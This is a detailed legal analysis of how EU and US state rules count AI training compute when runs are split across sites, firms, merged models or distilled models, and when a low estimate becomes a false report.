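A model trigger is a rule that applies once the training of one model passes a set number of operations, wherever the chips are. The European Commission's rule on which compute to count sets no condition on location. A developer that trains one model using 4×10^24 FLOP at each of three sites has used 1.2×10^25 FLOP in total, and must notify the Commission just as it would if it had used one site.

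Location still helps determine which state's law applies. New York's act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A developer that does a tenth of its training there must count the other nine-tenths too, and the act would still apply if the developer moved all its training elsewhere but offered the model to New Yorkers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois.

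A facility trigger applies to a single computing cluster, and a customer trigger applies to what one customer does through one cloud company. Dividing the work can change the legal result under either. The revoked Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) contained all three kinds of trigger.

The order's reporting threshold for models was 10^26 operations. A separate clause required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, a cluster counted as large if it had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, fast internal networking and machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter".

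About 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips reach the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second, at the peak speed the European Commission uses for the chip. Suppose a company had put 60,000 in each of two distant data centres. Neither site would have met the cluster test, so the company would have had no cluster to report. If it had then trained one model across both sites at half the peak speed, the training would have passed 10^26 operations in about 20 days, and the company would have had to report the model. It was less clear whether two neighbouring buildings on one campus counted as one "datacenter", because the order did not define the term.

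### Checks on cloud customers

The order also told the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. Its interim test covered a model only if it required more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster that was in a single data centre and met the same speed and networking figures. A foreign customer that split a run of 1.2×10^26 operations between two data centres could therefore have fallen outside the test, despite exceeding the compute threshold.

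In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article for the law firm Fenwick, Harned warned that advances in distributed training might let developers build frontier models without triggering the rules on clusters. He also wrote that the order's 10^26 model threshold depended on using a single data centre. That is true of the clause he cites, which covers reports on foreign cloud customers, but the developer's own duty to report had no such condition.

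California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required identity checks on cloud customers. According to Harned, it kept the order's figures for speed and networking but dropped the requirement of a single data centre. Splitting a run among one cloud company's buildings would not have affected whether the checks applied. Splitting it among several companies still might have, because the checks would have applied when a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model, and each company would have seen only its own share.

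The policy writer Dean Ball wrote *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* in Hyperdimensional after the veto of SB 1047, using "decentralised training" to mean training one model across several data centres. His main argument against compute thresholds was that if a rule requires checks only above a certain amount of compute, anyone who wants to avoid the checks can see how small to keep each part of the run. He expected the Commerce Department's rule on cloud customers to have this defect, because a compute threshold was the most likely way to exempt ordinary customers from the checks.

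### What decentralised training changes

In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange updates to the model's weights almost continuously, which requires very fast connections between them. In low-communication distributed training, groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange updates less often, so slower connections between distant sites may be good enough.

Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) judges that developers could train models above the legal thresholds by distributing training, but that the extra cost is currently "economically unpalatable". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is less sure about the largest models, because it is unclear how far low-communication training can keep up with the frontier. It still expects the trend to weaken rules that rely on regulators being able to see large clusters.

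Ball's argument is strong against facility and customer triggers, but it does not show that a developer escapes a model trigger, because the developer still has to add up its operations at every site. Ball describes the danger as training runs becoming less "legible to the state", which is a problem of detection. A developer that knows its total is 1.2×10^26 operations has the same duties whether or not anyone else knows it.

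However, a model trigger relies on the developer to report its own total, while a facility or customer trigger gives the regulator information from someone else. If splitting the run avoids those outside reports, the developer's duty remains, but a false total becomes harder to discover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that governing compute as a general capability would require control of all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. His objection applies more to finding developers that don't report than to requiring a known company to add up its own records.

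Rules that limit cluster size have no such fallback. *The Closing Window* (2026) acknowledges that regulators would need additional monitoring or restrictions if developers could train dangerous models across several permitted clusters. Regulators could lower the permitted size, but that would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive.

### When division becomes compute structuring

Many developers have ordinary reasons to use several sites, so doing so is poor evidence that a developer wants to avoid a law. Ball gives the example of a company that needs ten gigawatts of power and finds it easier to get two gigawatts in each of five places. Universities could also combine small clusters that are of little use for large models on their own.

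Whether a division is compute structuring depends on its purpose. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare it with transaction structuring in finance, where people break a large payment or deposit into smaller ones to avoid the reports that banks must make. The comparison fits customer triggers best, because a cloud company would report the computing jobs it sees, as a bank reports transactions, and in both cases the customer can try to keep each one small.

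Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting compute structuring is "probably both feasible and practical". Their case assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that these companies know who their customers are, and that they share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator. This sharing is only partly in place, and Seferis and Fist consider the obstacles mainly political. Their goal is to slow secret training rather than make it impossible, extending it from a maximum of about 18 months to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

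For developers that own their data centres, the assumption about cloud companies is the weakest part of the case, because no outside supplier records what they do. Where cloud records do exist, they might prove that four accounts contributed to one model, but to settle the legal question a regulator would still have to establish whether the account holders were one developer, a consortium or strangers.

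### Who answers for a shared model in the EU

A company that commissions a model and places it on the market is the model's provider, even if a contractor did all the training computation. A company that only hosts another developer's model in an online repository does not become its provider. The same should hold for a cloud company that rents out chips, although the Commission gives no example of one.

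When a consortium has several organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the facts. The Commission does not divide the compute among the members in either case, so a coordinator that performed 5 per cent of the operations can be responsible for a model trained with 1.2×10^25 FLOP in total.

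A contract can move the provider's role to another company, but it doesn't change the model's compute total. Suppose a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use on the EU market, but a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. The Commission would then treat the customer as the model's provider.

### Persons and affiliates in the American laws

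California, New York and Illinois all define an affiliate as a person that, directly or through intermediaries, controls another person, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Parents, subsidiaries and sister companies are therefore normally affiliates.

All three laws add affiliates' revenue together, but none expressly adds their compute. The California definitions, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, refer only to the computing power of "the person", and so do New York's. Since the legislatures included affiliates' revenue in the same set of definitions, a court would probably infer that they left affiliates out of the compute test on purpose.

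A person can "use" computing power without owning it. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, and the laws would not cover them if only a chip's owner counted as its user. A company that directs a whole training run can therefore have used all of the run's compute, even if sister companies own half the chips.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions in the three laws "materially identical", which is true of how they define a frontier model, but the laws differ on who counts as a person. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts joint ventures, syndicates and associations, as well as groups acting in concert. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill has nearly the same list.

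California's AI definitions do not include one for "person". The California Business and Professions Code's *Person defined* (1977), in a chapter of the same code on enforcing competition rules, includes "associations and other organizations of persons", but it applies only to that chapter. A Californian regulator could cite it to show how broad the word can be, but a developer could answer that the legislature knew how to write a broad definition and did not put one in SB 53.

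New York also exempts the Empire AI consortium by name. This suggests that its legislature thought the act could otherwise cover a consortium, though legislatures sometimes add exemptions only as a precaution. California may revisit its wording, since Goodwin notes that the Department of Technology's yearly review also covers the definition of a frontier developer. The department could recommend combining affiliates' compute as well as their revenue.

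### Two subsidiaries that each train half

Suppose two subsidiaries of the same parent company each perform half the operations for one model, using 6×10^24 FLOP each, for a total of 1.2×10^25. If one subsidiary puts the model on the EU market, the natural conclusion is that the other worked on its behalf and that the first must notify the Commission. Claiming to be independent would not help them if they trained in sequence, because the second subsidiary would have added as much compute as the model already had, well above the one-third threshold for outside modifiers.

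At ten times the scale, each subsidiary uses 6×10^25 operations, and on a narrow reading of California's law, neither is a frontier developer. The regulator's best answer is to look for whoever directed the run. If the parent approved one design, one budget and one schedule, it "initiated the training" and intended to use the full 1.2×10^26 operations. The same argument applies to a subsidiary if it was in charge. Some person or team must normally have planned the whole run, because training half a model is not a complete project.

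In New York, the regulator could instead treat the two subsidiaries as a group acting in concert, and their joint plan would be the evidence. The same approach is available in Illinois, where each subsidiary might also be a frontier developer by itself, because the state's definition does not depend on how much computing power each person used.

Revenue is simpler. If each subsidiary earns $300 million a year, their combined $600 million makes either of them a large developer, provided that it is a frontier developer. On the narrow Californian reading, neither is a frontier developer, so the rule on affiliates' revenue does not apply.

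### A joint venture

Companies X and Y, each with revenue of $2 billion, set up a jointly owned company that trains a model with 1.2×10^26 operations. The new company is a person under all three state laws and did all of the training computation itself, so it is a frontier developer. The model is also far above the EU's 10^25 threshold. The provider under EU law is the joint company if it releases the model under its own name, or X if X commissioned the model and markets it as its own.

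It is harder to determine whether the joint company is a large developer. It has no revenue yet, so the answer depends on whether X or Y controls it. If X owns 51 per cent of the voting shares, X almost certainly controls the joint company, and X's $2 billion in revenue counts. If X and Y own half each and neither can decide alone, the joint company can argue that nobody controls it and that it is therefore not a large developer. The regulator would answer that X and Y control it together. None of the three laws defines control, so a small change in the shareholding could decide whether the heaviest duties apply.

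X and Y might also cooperate by contract without forming a company. New York and Illinois list joint ventures in their definitions of "person", so the venture can be the developer there. In California, a regulator would have to persuade a court that the venture is a person, or that either X or Y used all the computing power.

### A volunteer network with no coordinator

Ball imagines an extreme case, which he thinks unlikely, where AI training resembles Folding@home, a project in which millions of people lent spare computing capacity to simulate proteins. Suppose nobody manages the project and 10,000 volunteers contribute equally to a model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations. Each volunteer then performs 1.2×10^22 operations.

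The model is above every threshold, but the EU has no obvious provider to hold responsible. Without a coordinator, the Commission can only try to treat the collaborative itself as the provider. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes an "other body", but a crowd with no rules or representatives may not be one. The Act also requires that someone supply the model "in the course of a commercial activity", and volunteers who post the weights as a hobby could deny that their activity is commercial. If a company then builds the model into a product, the Commission could try to treat that company as the provider, as it does when a developer has excluded the EU market. The company would reply that it neither developed the model nor had it developed.

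American regulators could start with whoever launched the project. Even if a network no longer has a coordinator, one person may have written the training program and started the run. If that founder meant the volunteers' machines to perform more than 10^26 operations, regulators could fairly argue that the founder initiated the training and intended to use that much computing power. The argument is weaker if the founder expected a small experiment and had no part in the network's growth.

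New York and Illinois could also treat the volunteers as a group acting in concert. People who knowingly joined a common project fit that description better than people who rented out spare capacity without knowing its use. The group would then have to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it has no officer to do either.

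## How are merged models, distilled models and synthetic data counted?

A developer can also divide training among several models and combine the results afterwards. Under the EU guidelines, if a new model takes over an older model's weights, the developer must include the computation that trained those weights. If the new model learns only from an older model's outputs, the developer counts the computation used to produce those outputs but not the computation used to train the older model. The American state laws have no specific rule for either case.

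### The Commission's list

The European Commission lists what belongs in the cumulative total in an annex to its guidelines, with reasons for only some of the items.

| Computation | In the total? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training any weights that the developer merges, averages or uses as starting values | Yes | None beyond the general rule that compute counts if it contributes to capabilities |
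| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes | The developer needed the discarded samples in order to select the others |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Training distillation teachers | No | None |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No | None |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data | No | The model benefits only through what people learned |
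| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They do not improve the model |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None |

Discarded samples can be hard to distinguish from a failed experiment. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. If a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards all the results, none of the compute counts. If a developer generates a huge batch, finds nearly all of it useless and keeps one sample in a thousand, the Commission's reason for counting discarded samples would apply to the whole batch. Keeping a few samples could therefore use up far more of the developer's compute allowance than keeping none.

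The rule on private data also covers data that someone else generated. If a developer buys two trillion tokens of unpublished synthetic text, the supplier's computation contributed to the model just as the developer's own would have. The developer may not know how large the supplier's model was or how many samples the supplier rejected, so it would have to estimate that computation.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers that the developer scores and does not publish. These answers are also private synthetic data, so the compute for writing them should count. The Commission excludes the training of a reward model, which scores the answers, but its list does not mention the compute for running one. That compute probably counts under the general rule. Thomson Reuters took the cautious approach and included its scoring models in the totals for both Thomson models.

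### Averaging four separate models

Suppose a company trains four models of the same design from scratch, using 4×10^24 FLOP for each, and averages their weights. Each model is below the 10^25 threshold, and if each has 100 billion parameters, the averaging adds a negligible 4×10^11 or so operations. The merged model still counts as 1.6×10^25 FLOP, because the company must add up the compute used to train all four. The company must notify the Commission once it can reasonably foresee the merger.

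That total probably overstates the model's abilities. Averaging tends to work badly on models that started from different random weights, because parameters in the same position serve different functions. The company could cite poor test results to try to rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities. The European Commission would consider those results together with how far the total exceeds the threshold.

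The outcome is less clear if the four models come from four other companies. An independent developer that downloads and averages them has a model at 1.6×10^25 FLOP but has done almost no computation itself. Under a plain reading of the one-third rule for downstream modifiers, it is far below the threshold for becoming a provider. The Commission could argue that merging brings in the training of the other three models, which would make the modification 1.2×10^25 FLOP, three times the compute of the first model. The annex supports that argument only indirectly, because it explains how to calculate a model's total compute but does not say which developer performed the modification.

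### Specialists that share a base

Developers have more reason to merge models that started from the same weights. Team Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on the Canadian company's language model, describes training separate expert models in areas such as code, mathematics and safety, then merging their weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used distillation instead. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training specialists from one base model and using them to write training data for the final model. Both methods give the developer one general model with the skills of several specialised ones, which is an ordinary engineering aim.

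Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6×10^24 FLOP, makes four copies, and trains each copy for another 8×10^23 in a different field. It then merges the four specialists. If the developer counts the base once, the total is

6×10^24 + 4 × (8×10^23) = 9.2×10^24 FLOP,

which is below the EU threshold. If it counts the base again for each specialist, the total is

4 × (6×10^24 + 8×10^23) = 2.72×10^25 FLOP,

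nearly three times the threshold. The European Commission tells providers to include "the training compute used to train the combined model weights" and does not explain what to do when those weights share a history.

The argument for counting the base four times is based first on that wording. Each specialist's weights took 6.8×10^24 FLOP to produce, and the developer combined four sets of them. The same method also applies to four unrelated models, so a developer that merges downloaded models would not have to find out which ones share an ancestor. It errs on the side of caution, and a provider that thinks the result is too high can still contest the presumption.

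The case for counting the base training once is stronger. The AI Act refers to the computation used for a model's training, and the base training took place only once. Under the Commission's hardware formula, the additional 1.8×10^25 FLOP would correspond to no chip time.

Counting the base repeatedly would also give absurd results for weight averaging, a common technique that the Commission mentions by name. A developer may save copies of a model near the end of a single run and average them to get a steadier result. If the run took 5×10^24 FLOP and the developer averaged the copies from 96, 98 and 100 per cent of the way through, repeated counting would give 1.47×10^25 and put the model over the threshold, even though the three copies are nearly identical.

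A developer should therefore be able to use the lower figure, but 9.2×10^24 is close to the threshold. Allowing for the 30 per cent error that the European Commission accepts, the true total could be almost 1.2×10^25. The Commission expects providers to document the assumptions behind their estimates. A note that the base model was trained once and counted once would help the developer show that it didn't choose the lower figure just because it was convenient.

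A developer may also train specialists that it does not merge. Suppose it trains six, tests them and merges the best four. The rule on merging covers only the weights that the developer combined, so the total is again 9.2×10^24. Adding the two rejected specialists raises it to 1.08×10^25. The Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed them to select the best, and that reasoning applies equally to rejected specialists. The developer can reply that the rejected specialists' weights contributed nothing to the final model and that its engineers learned from them only which specialists to leave out. The wording of the annex favours the developer, despite the Commission's reasoning about samples.

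### Using the four models as teachers

The company with four separate models of 4×10^24 FLOP could use them as distillation teachers instead of averaging them. Suppose it trains a new student with 100 billion parameters, starting from random weights, on 10 trillion tokens. The training takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6×10^24 FLOP.

Of those tokens, 2 trillion are private text that the teachers wrote, and each teacher also has 100 billion parameters. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter instead of the six needed for training, so generating the data adds

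2 × 10^11 × (2×10^12) = 4×10^23 FLOP.

The student's total is 6.4×10^24, well below the threshold. The company has used 2.24×10^25 for the teachers, the data and the student together, but the 1.6×10^25 used to train the teachers does not count toward the student's total, though all of it counted when the company averaged the same four models.

Discarded samples could change the result. If the company keeps one sample in ten, as in the Commission's example, its teacher models must generate 20 trillion tokens to supply 2 trillion. Generation then takes 4×10^24 FLOP and brings the total to exactly 10^25. The presumption applies only above that figure, so any further training would trigger it. If the company had published all the generated data, the 4×10^24 FLOP would not count, although publishing data solely for that purpose would raise a question about the company's motive.

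Instead of generating new text, a teacher can read existing text and supply its probabilities for each next token, which the student learns to imitate. If the teacher in this example did so for all 10 trillion tokens, it would perform another 2×10^24 FLOP. The annex does not mention this method. The compute should probably count, because it produced new, private training material and contributed to the student's capabilities, though a developer could argue that the text itself is not synthetic.

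### Why leave out the teacher?

Excluding the teacher's training compute is an exception to the Commission's general rule, because that training contributes to the student's capabilities. The Commission does not explain the exception, but it has practical advantages. A developer that learns from another company's model often cannot find out how much compute was used to train it. Counting the teacher's compute would also give a tiny student the full total of a very large model, even if the student had acquired only a small part of the teacher's ability.

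The exception has a drawback, because two student models with the same compute total can differ greatly in ability. Pistillo and Villalobos examined this problem before the Commission published its guidelines. They grouped distillation with kickstarting and reincarnation, two techniques that use an earlier model to speed up the training of a new one, and called all three model reuse. They warned that a developer could use these techniques to match or even surpass an existing model while staying below a threshold that the new model would otherwise have crossed.

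They recommended that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about ten times when applying thresholds to reused models. With a tenfold saving, the student at 6.4×10^24 would be as capable as a model trained from scratch with 6.4×10^25. Applying that factor to every student would in effect lower the EU threshold to 10^24 for distilled models. A 100-billion-parameter student would reach that level after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

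The figure is more useful for showing the size of the problem than as a fixed multiplier. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that current estimates of such savings come from experiments not designed to measure them. Ten is also the top of their range, and a student model that takes a fifth of its data from teacher models may gain much less than one trained entirely on their outputs. Regulators would also have to decide how much training on other models' outputs makes a model distilled, since text from the public internet already includes such outputs.

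### Is a distilled version the same model?

In the annex, the European Commission excludes a teacher model's training from the count, even if the teacher "coincides with the concerned model". This is hard to reconcile with the lifecycle rule, which the Commission adopted partly because developers keep distilling their own models. If a distilled version is part of the same model's lifecycle, its teacher's training would seem to count.

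The conflict matters when a company distils its own specialists, as DeepSeek did. Suppose the company with the 6×10^24 base and the four specialists does not merge them. The specialists write 2 trillion tokens of private text, and the company trains the base on it. With 100 billion parameters, the count is as follows:

| Work | FLOP | In the total under the annex? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base | 6.0×10^24 | Yes |
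| Training the four specialists | 3.2×10^24 | No |
| Writing 2 trillion tokens | 4×10^23 | Yes |
| Training the base on them | 1.2×10^24 | Yes |

Under the annex, the total is 7.6×10^24. A regulator relying on the lifecycle rule could argue that training the specialists was a stage in developing the same model and contributed to its capabilities. The total would then be 1.08×10^25, and the company would have to notify.

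The annex should prevail because it deals specifically with counting, whereas the Commission uses the lifecycle mainly to explain how long a provider must keep up its documentation, copyright policy and risk assessments. The words about a teacher that "coincides" with the model also show that the Commission considered a provider distilling its own work and still excluded the teacher.

The 6×10^24 FLOP that trained the base still counts, even though it also helped to train the specialists, which started from the base's weights. The Commission requires providers to include any compute that directly updated the model's parameters. Without that rule, a literal reading of the exclusion for teachers' training would reduce the total to 1.6×10^24, although 7.2×10^24 went into training the final model's own weights. With the rule, the exclusion covers only compute that reached the model solely through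 the specialists' outputs.

How a smaller version of a large model is counted also depends on whether it inherits the large model's weights. Suppose a company has already notified a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP. If it makes a small model by removing some of the large one's parameters and continuing to train the rest, the small model inherits weights, so the full 3×10^25 FLOP counts toward its total. The same applies to a quantised copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits. If the company instead trains a student model from random weights on the large model's outputs, the student has its own total, which may be below the threshold.

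Whether that student also escapes the large model's duties depends on whether it is a separate model. The European Commission's consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025), stated explicitly that another large pre-training run by the same company produces a distinct model. The final guidelines omit that sentence from their passage on the lifecycle, but they still treat a large pre-training run as the start of a model's life. A student trained from random weights on 10 trillion tokens has had such a run, so it is best seen as a new model.

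The draft would also have treated a company's changes to its own model as a new model if they used more than a third of the relevant threshold. The Commission abandoned that approach. Orrick's law firm comparison, *EU Commission* (2025), notes that under the final text a provider's later development never creates a new model. This is accurate for work on existing weights but would be too broad if applied to a student model that starts from random weights.

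The law firm DLA Piper goes further in its summary of the guidelines, saying that developers of distilled and quantised versions of models above 10^23 FLOP must count the compute used to create the original. That is right for quantised versions but hard to reconcile with the annex for distilled ones. The 10^23 test counts only compute that directly updated the model's own parameters, and training a teacher model updates the teacher's parameters. DLA Piper may have relied on the lifecycle rule to treat the original and the distilled version as one model. A developer that followed its advice would count more compute than the Commission asks for.

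### Weights and outputs under the American laws

The counting clause that California, New York and Illinois share does not mention merging, distillation or synthetic data. Its wording best fits specialists that share a base. If the figures in that example are multiplied by ten, the base takes 6×10^25 operations and each of the four specialists takes another 8×10^24. The base is the original training run, and the work on each specialist is subsequent fine-tuning of an earlier model. The natural total is 9.2×10^25, below the American threshold of 10^26, and nothing in the text suggests counting the original run four times.

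The statutes apply less clearly to a merger of four separately trained models. If each took 4×10^25 operations, a regulator would want to count the merged model at 1.6×10^26. It could argue that the merged model "was trained using" all of that computing power, or that adding the other three models was a material modification of the first. The developer would reply that the statutes refer to a single original training run and that the modification's only computation was the averaging. The regulator has the better argument, because every parameter in the merged model depends on all four runs, but this reading is less certain than in the EU.

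The compute used to train a teacher model probably does not count toward the student's total. Distillation leaves the teacher unchanged and produces a different model, so it is hard to call it a modification that the developer made to the teacher. Whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts is less clear, because the lists of what to include are not exhaustive. The compute a model uses to write answers during reinforcement learning is easier to classify, because it is part of the reinforcement learning that the statutes expressly count.

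### New York's deleted distillation clause

New York's original RAISE Act covered any model produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model if the compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The original bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B*, defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

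The $5 million test would have covered models trained with far less compute than the main threshold of 10^26 operations. At an assumed $2 per hour for an H100 chip running at half its peak speed, $5 million buys about 4.5×10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of that threshold. But the clause applied only if the teacher was itself a frontier model, so using four teachers trained with 4×10^25 operations each would not have triggered it. It also did not cover a student as large as its teacher. A company that distilled someone else's frontier model would not have become a "large developer" under the bill unless it had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models.

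The March 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, removed the clause on distilled models by repealing the earlier article and writing a new definition of a frontier model. A summary in the National Law Review describes the amended law as still covering distilled models, but it treats the amendments as not yet enacted and does not match the final text.

A developer can now argue that New York's legislature deliberately removed a distillation rule, so a court should not read "material modifications" broadly enough to count the teacher model's compute. A regulator could reply that the legislature was replacing the whole definition to match California's and had no particular view on distillation. Even so, the regulator would need a basis in the text for counting the teacher's compute, and the new definition contains very little wording that supports it.

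A federal bill from July 2026, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would not resolve the question. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and almost the same counting clause, with "substantial modification" in place of "material modifications", and its definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation.

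## When does a split become a false or missing report?

A company that splits its training breaks the reporting rules if its model has crossed a threshold and it leaves the regulator uninformed or misinformed. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9.0×10^24 FLOP and later trains it with another 2.0×10^24. The total is 1.1×10^25, so the EU presumption applies. The developer could fail to send a notice. It could give a wrong figure, for example by answering 9.0×10^24 when the European Commission asks for the total. It could give a misleading account of its method, by truthfully stating that pre-training took 9.0×10^24 and letting the Commission assume that this was all the training. Or it could fail to correct a figure that has become wrong, if it honestly forecast 9.0×10^24 before the second stage was planned.

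A developer can commit any of these wrongs with a run on a single cluster, and four companies that share a run can report it properly. Splitting a run makes it easier to omit something, by accident or on purpose, because more people hold the records.

### The EU notice, step by step

Article 52(1) of the AI Act, whose current wording appears in the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the requirement, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Two weeks is the outer limit, so a company that is ready to notify sooner should not wait.

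The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's training compute before pre-training begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the notice may be due before training starts. If it is below, the provider should keep monitoring its compute for the rest of the model's life. The developer in the example has nothing to notify while it plans only 9.0×10^24, but its decision to add the second stage starts the two-week notification period. If it decides on a Friday, the period normally begins on the Monday, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) counts from the next working day.

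The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. The European Commission's guidelines ask for the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Rounding can make a model above the threshold appear to be exactly at it, where the presumption does not apply. For example, a total of 1.04×10^25 appears in the notice as 1.0×10^25. Because the rounding affects only how the provider states the figure, the provider should compare the unrounded estimate with the threshold.

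A provider that considers its model harmless can argue this in the notice, but it must perform the duties while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. The Commission can reverse its decision if the provider's information turns out to be substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. This procedure gives some providers a reason to understate their compute even when they notify, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A provider that reports 1.1×10^25 instead of 2.9×10^25 has a better chance of being exempted.

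If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not delay them. A developer that crosses the threshold in September 2026 and is found out in March 2028 has missed a notice and may also have gone 18 months without the required evaluations, risk controls and security. If the Commission designates a model on other grounds, the duties apply only from the day it informs the provider.

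However, a company that hasn't filed a notice is not always in breach, because providers that placed models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The European Commission applies this transition to such a model's whole lifecycle, including later training by the same provider. A company may therefore prefer to call a large new round of training an update to an old model. Under the lifecycle rule, the new compute is added to the old, but the company can argue that the later deadline still applies.

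The duty to correct a figure depends on what the provider has already told the Commission. A provider that was below the threshold must notify the Commission once it learns that its total has crossed the threshold or will do so. A provider that has received an exemption must notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines expressly requires a new figure when a provider has already notified a model at 1.2×10^25 FLOP and then trains it to 3×10^25. An outdated figure matters less in that case because the model is already subject to the full duties.

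### How much error the Commission tolerates

The European Commission lets providers use any estimation method if the result is, in their "best judgement", accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. Because the margin is a percentage of the estimate, a figure of 9.0×10^24 is compatible with a true total anywhere from 6.3×10^24 to

1.3 × (9.0×10^24) = 1.17×10^25 FLOP.

A provider that honestly estimates 9.0×10^24 may therefore have a model above the threshold and send no notice. The same can happen with any estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 10^25. With a lower estimate, the true total is below the threshold even if the error is the full 30 per cent.

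The presumption depends on the computation actually used, so it applies to a model at 1.15×10^25 whatever its provider estimated. The error margin in the Commission's guidelines does not raise the threshold to 1.3×10^25, but the Commission would struggle to call a provider negligent for an error within that margin. The provider loses this protection once it learns a more accurate figure.

A harder question is whether a provider can deliberately choose a low-end estimate. A company might plan to run 10,000 H100 chips for 26 days, which would perform 2.22×10^25 operations at peak speed. Its earlier runs achieved 40 to 50 per cent of peak speed and averaged 47 per cent, so its best estimate is 1.04×10^25. If it assumes 40 per cent instead, the estimate falls to 8.9×10^24, and it appears to have nothing to notify.

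The guidelines' 30 per cent margin does not entitle a company to rely on an estimate of 8.9×10^24 when it believes the true figure is 1.04×10^25. Read literally, the guidelines seem to allow this, because the true figure lies within 30 per cent of the estimate and the company can therefore judge the estimate accurate enough. But the European Commission grants the margin for "the difficulties providers may face in obtaining precise estimates", and a company that already has a better estimate has no such difficulty. The guidelines also cannot change Article 52. A company whose best estimate is above 10^25 can reasonably foresee that the model will exceed the threshold, and the Commission considers that enough to require a notice.

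The provider must document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty in the result. If it writes down that it assumed 40 per cent and that its earlier runs averaged 47, the record shows that it picked the lower value. If it leaves out the average, the record is misleading. It could defend 40 per cent only if it had a technical reason to expect this run to be less efficient, such as slower connections between sites, and had that reason before it saw whether the estimate was above or below the threshold.

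A company can also mislead through its choice of method. It may calculate training compute from chip use or from the model's parameters and training tokens, and the two results will rarely match. It can choose the method with more reliable inputs, but if it calculates both, discards the higher result and describes the lower as its only estimate, it has hidden a known uncertainty. The formula based on parameters and tokens also undercounts compute when training uses very long texts. A company that knows this and uses the formula without disclosing the undercount gives a misleading account of its method, even if every input is correct.

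The 30 per cent margin also doesn't cover a stage that the company left out. It applies to imprecision in estimating the compute that counts, and the guidelines separately tell providers to include all of that compute. The margin therefore doesn't excuse the omission of 2.0×10^24 in the opening example, even though that is only 22 per cent of the reported 9.0×10^24.

### Information requests and fines

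A developer that believes its model is below the threshold sends no notice, so its compute figure usually stays in its own files unless the European Commission asks for it. *Article 91* of the AI Act allows the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model for its documentation and anything else needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may answer for a company, but the company remains fully responsible for the answer.

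This power covers almost every developer near 10^25, because a model of that size is nearly always a general-purpose model and its developer already has the ordinary duties of a provider. It fits a divided run less well, because Article 91 allows requests to "the provider", which leaves out a cloud company, a contractor that performed one stage, and an independent modifier that stayed below the one-third line. The Commission can ask the provider what its contractor did, but it cannot use the article to ask the contractor.

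The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the rule on fines, which also applies only to providers. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. One with €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15 per cent of its turnover.

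To fine a provider, the Commission must find that it acted "intentionally or negligently". A provider that estimated its compute carefully but got the number wrong has done neither. Not knowing the total is no defence for a provider that never counted its compute, because a careful company would have counted. That provider may be negligent even if it hasn't evaded anything.

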